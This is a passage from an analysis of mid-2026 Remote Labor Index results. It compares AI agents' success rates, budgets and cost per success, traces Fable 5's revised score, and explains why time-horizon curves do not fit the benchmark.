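Running Opus 4.8 in the 2025 setup would be another way to divide the increase between the model and the setup, and it might give a different answer. A better setup probably helps a better model more, because a model that can't operate Blender gains nothing from having it, and one that stops after ten minutes gains little from being given 24 hours. If so, part of the increase comes from the combination and can't be credited to either one alone.

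Two other comparisons suggest that the models mattered a great deal. In one, Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% in the upgraded scaffolds, so more time and software were clearly not enough by themselves to produce scores like those of July. However, that run had neither Claude Code nor, as far as is known, a critic.

Among the three models in the July setup, Fable 5 completed 38 projects, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are the closest to a fair comparison of models, because both ran in Claude Code with the same desktop, time limit and critic loop. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects is too large to dismiss as chance. Even if the two models never completed the same project, the least favorable case, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and any overlap would lower it. GPT-5.5 completed five fewer projects than Opus 4.8, but that difference is not significant on the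 same test, and the two ran in different companies' scaffolds.

Fable 5's budget was $150, three times Opus 4.8's $50, which makes its lead harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety explains that Fable 5 costs more per token, so it needed a larger budget to finish most projects without reaching the limit. The larger budget may have paid for about as much work as Opus 4.8's did, or for considerably more, but it is hard to tell without the number of tokens each model used. The Center plans to study the effect of budget separately.

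The budgets also put an upper bound on what each success cost, counting the money spent on failures:

GPT-5.5: 240 × $50 / 15 = $800

Opus 4.8: 240 × $50 / 20 = $600

Fable 5: 240 × $150 / 38 ≈ $950

The real costs were lower because most runs stopped before reaching the limit. In October 2025, the equivalent figure for the six agents together was about $135, based on the average cost of a deliverable. The professionals charged an average of $632.60. An agent's success rate can therefore rise sharply while each success becomes more expensive, and by this measure Fable 5 was not necessarily better value than Opus 4.8.

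### What became of Manus's lead

Manus was the best agent in October 2025 but had fallen well behind by July 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on two and three more projects than Manus 1.6 Max, differences that could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 13 more, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference and would be significant on the exact test no matter how many projects both agents succeeded on.

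This fits the idea that Manus led at first because of its software. By October, its maker had spent months tuning a scaffold, while the plain models ran in scaffolds that suited the work less well. Once Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had scaffolds from their own makers, with more time and better tools, any advantage Manus had would have shrunk or disappeared. But the later scores would look much the same if Manus's one-project lead in October was luck, because newer models would have passed it anyway.

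The later results also don't show that plain models are better than agent products, because Claude Code, Codex CLI and Claude Cowork are themselves products that their makers built and tuned. The October distinction between the two types mostly no longer applied by 2026, when every leading entry was a model running in software from the same company. Manus has no published score for any version after 1.6 Max. A current version running on a 2026 model might succeed on far more than seven projects, and the researchers would have to test one to find out whether Manus's design still adds anything.

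### Why Fable 5 first appeared at 16.1%

Early reports of the July results gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, not 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, used the higher figure, and so did The Decoder, which explained that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder added that Fable 5 would still have 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects. Both percentages correspond to 35 successes:

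35/218 = 16.1%; 35/240 = 14.6%.

The restriction was an export-control order that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, until 1 July, according to *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post by the cybersecurity company Immersive Labs. The researchers must therefore have generated the first 218 deliverables by about 13 June. 新智元 reported on 12 July that, according to the Center for AI Safety, the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out probably didn't distort the score much.

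By 29 July the Center was giving the score as 15.8%, in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). Most likely, the researchers ran the missing projects once Fable 5 was available again and it completed three of them, bringing its total to 38 out of 240, or 15.83%. The Center has not confirmed this, and its revised results page gives the new score without mentioning the missing projects or the earlier figure. The count of 38 is a fairly safe inference but not certain, because some other fractions, such as 36 out of 228, also round to 15.8%.

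If the researchers finished the set in July, they probably used a slightly different version of Fable 5. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, reports that Anthropic had added a new cybersecurity filter, which passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on Mercor's software engineering test fell by about ten percentage points, while its results on professional services hardly changed. The filter can't have affected the Remote Labor Index much, because at its earlier rate Fable 5 would have completed three or four of the last 22 projects, and it apparently completed three.

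### Success did not fall on longer jobs

In the Center for AI Safety's July chart, each newer model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals had spent on a project increased.

This was a surprise for anyone who thinks of AI progress in terms of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. To calculate it, researchers usually fit a curve such as

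P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t))),

where t is the time a person needs and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance when log t = a/b. If success doesn't depend on length, b is zero and the horizon is undefined. If success rises with length, b is negative and the formula gives the shortest job the model can do reliably, which makes no sense as a limit on its ability. The Center concluded that the method doesn't suit the Remote Labor Index and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

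A likely reason is that the projects vary so much in type. Within software, a longer job usually has more parts that can go wrong. But the whole set may also include short jobs that require a skill models lack, such as playing a real-time game to test it, and long jobs that are mostly coding. Longer jobs could still be harder within each type of work, even if combining the types hides the pattern. The Center has not published results by both field and length, and even Fable 5's 38 successes would be weak evidence once divided that way.

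The newer models' results show no sign that short jobs were easier. This weakens one possible objection to the October ranking, that an agent could have gained places simply because the set contained many short jobs. The 25 successes in October weren't confined to tiny jobs either. Professionals had charged an average of about $231 for those jobs, slightly more than the median of $200 for the whole set. The kind of work in the test is much more likely to have affected the order than the length of the jobs.
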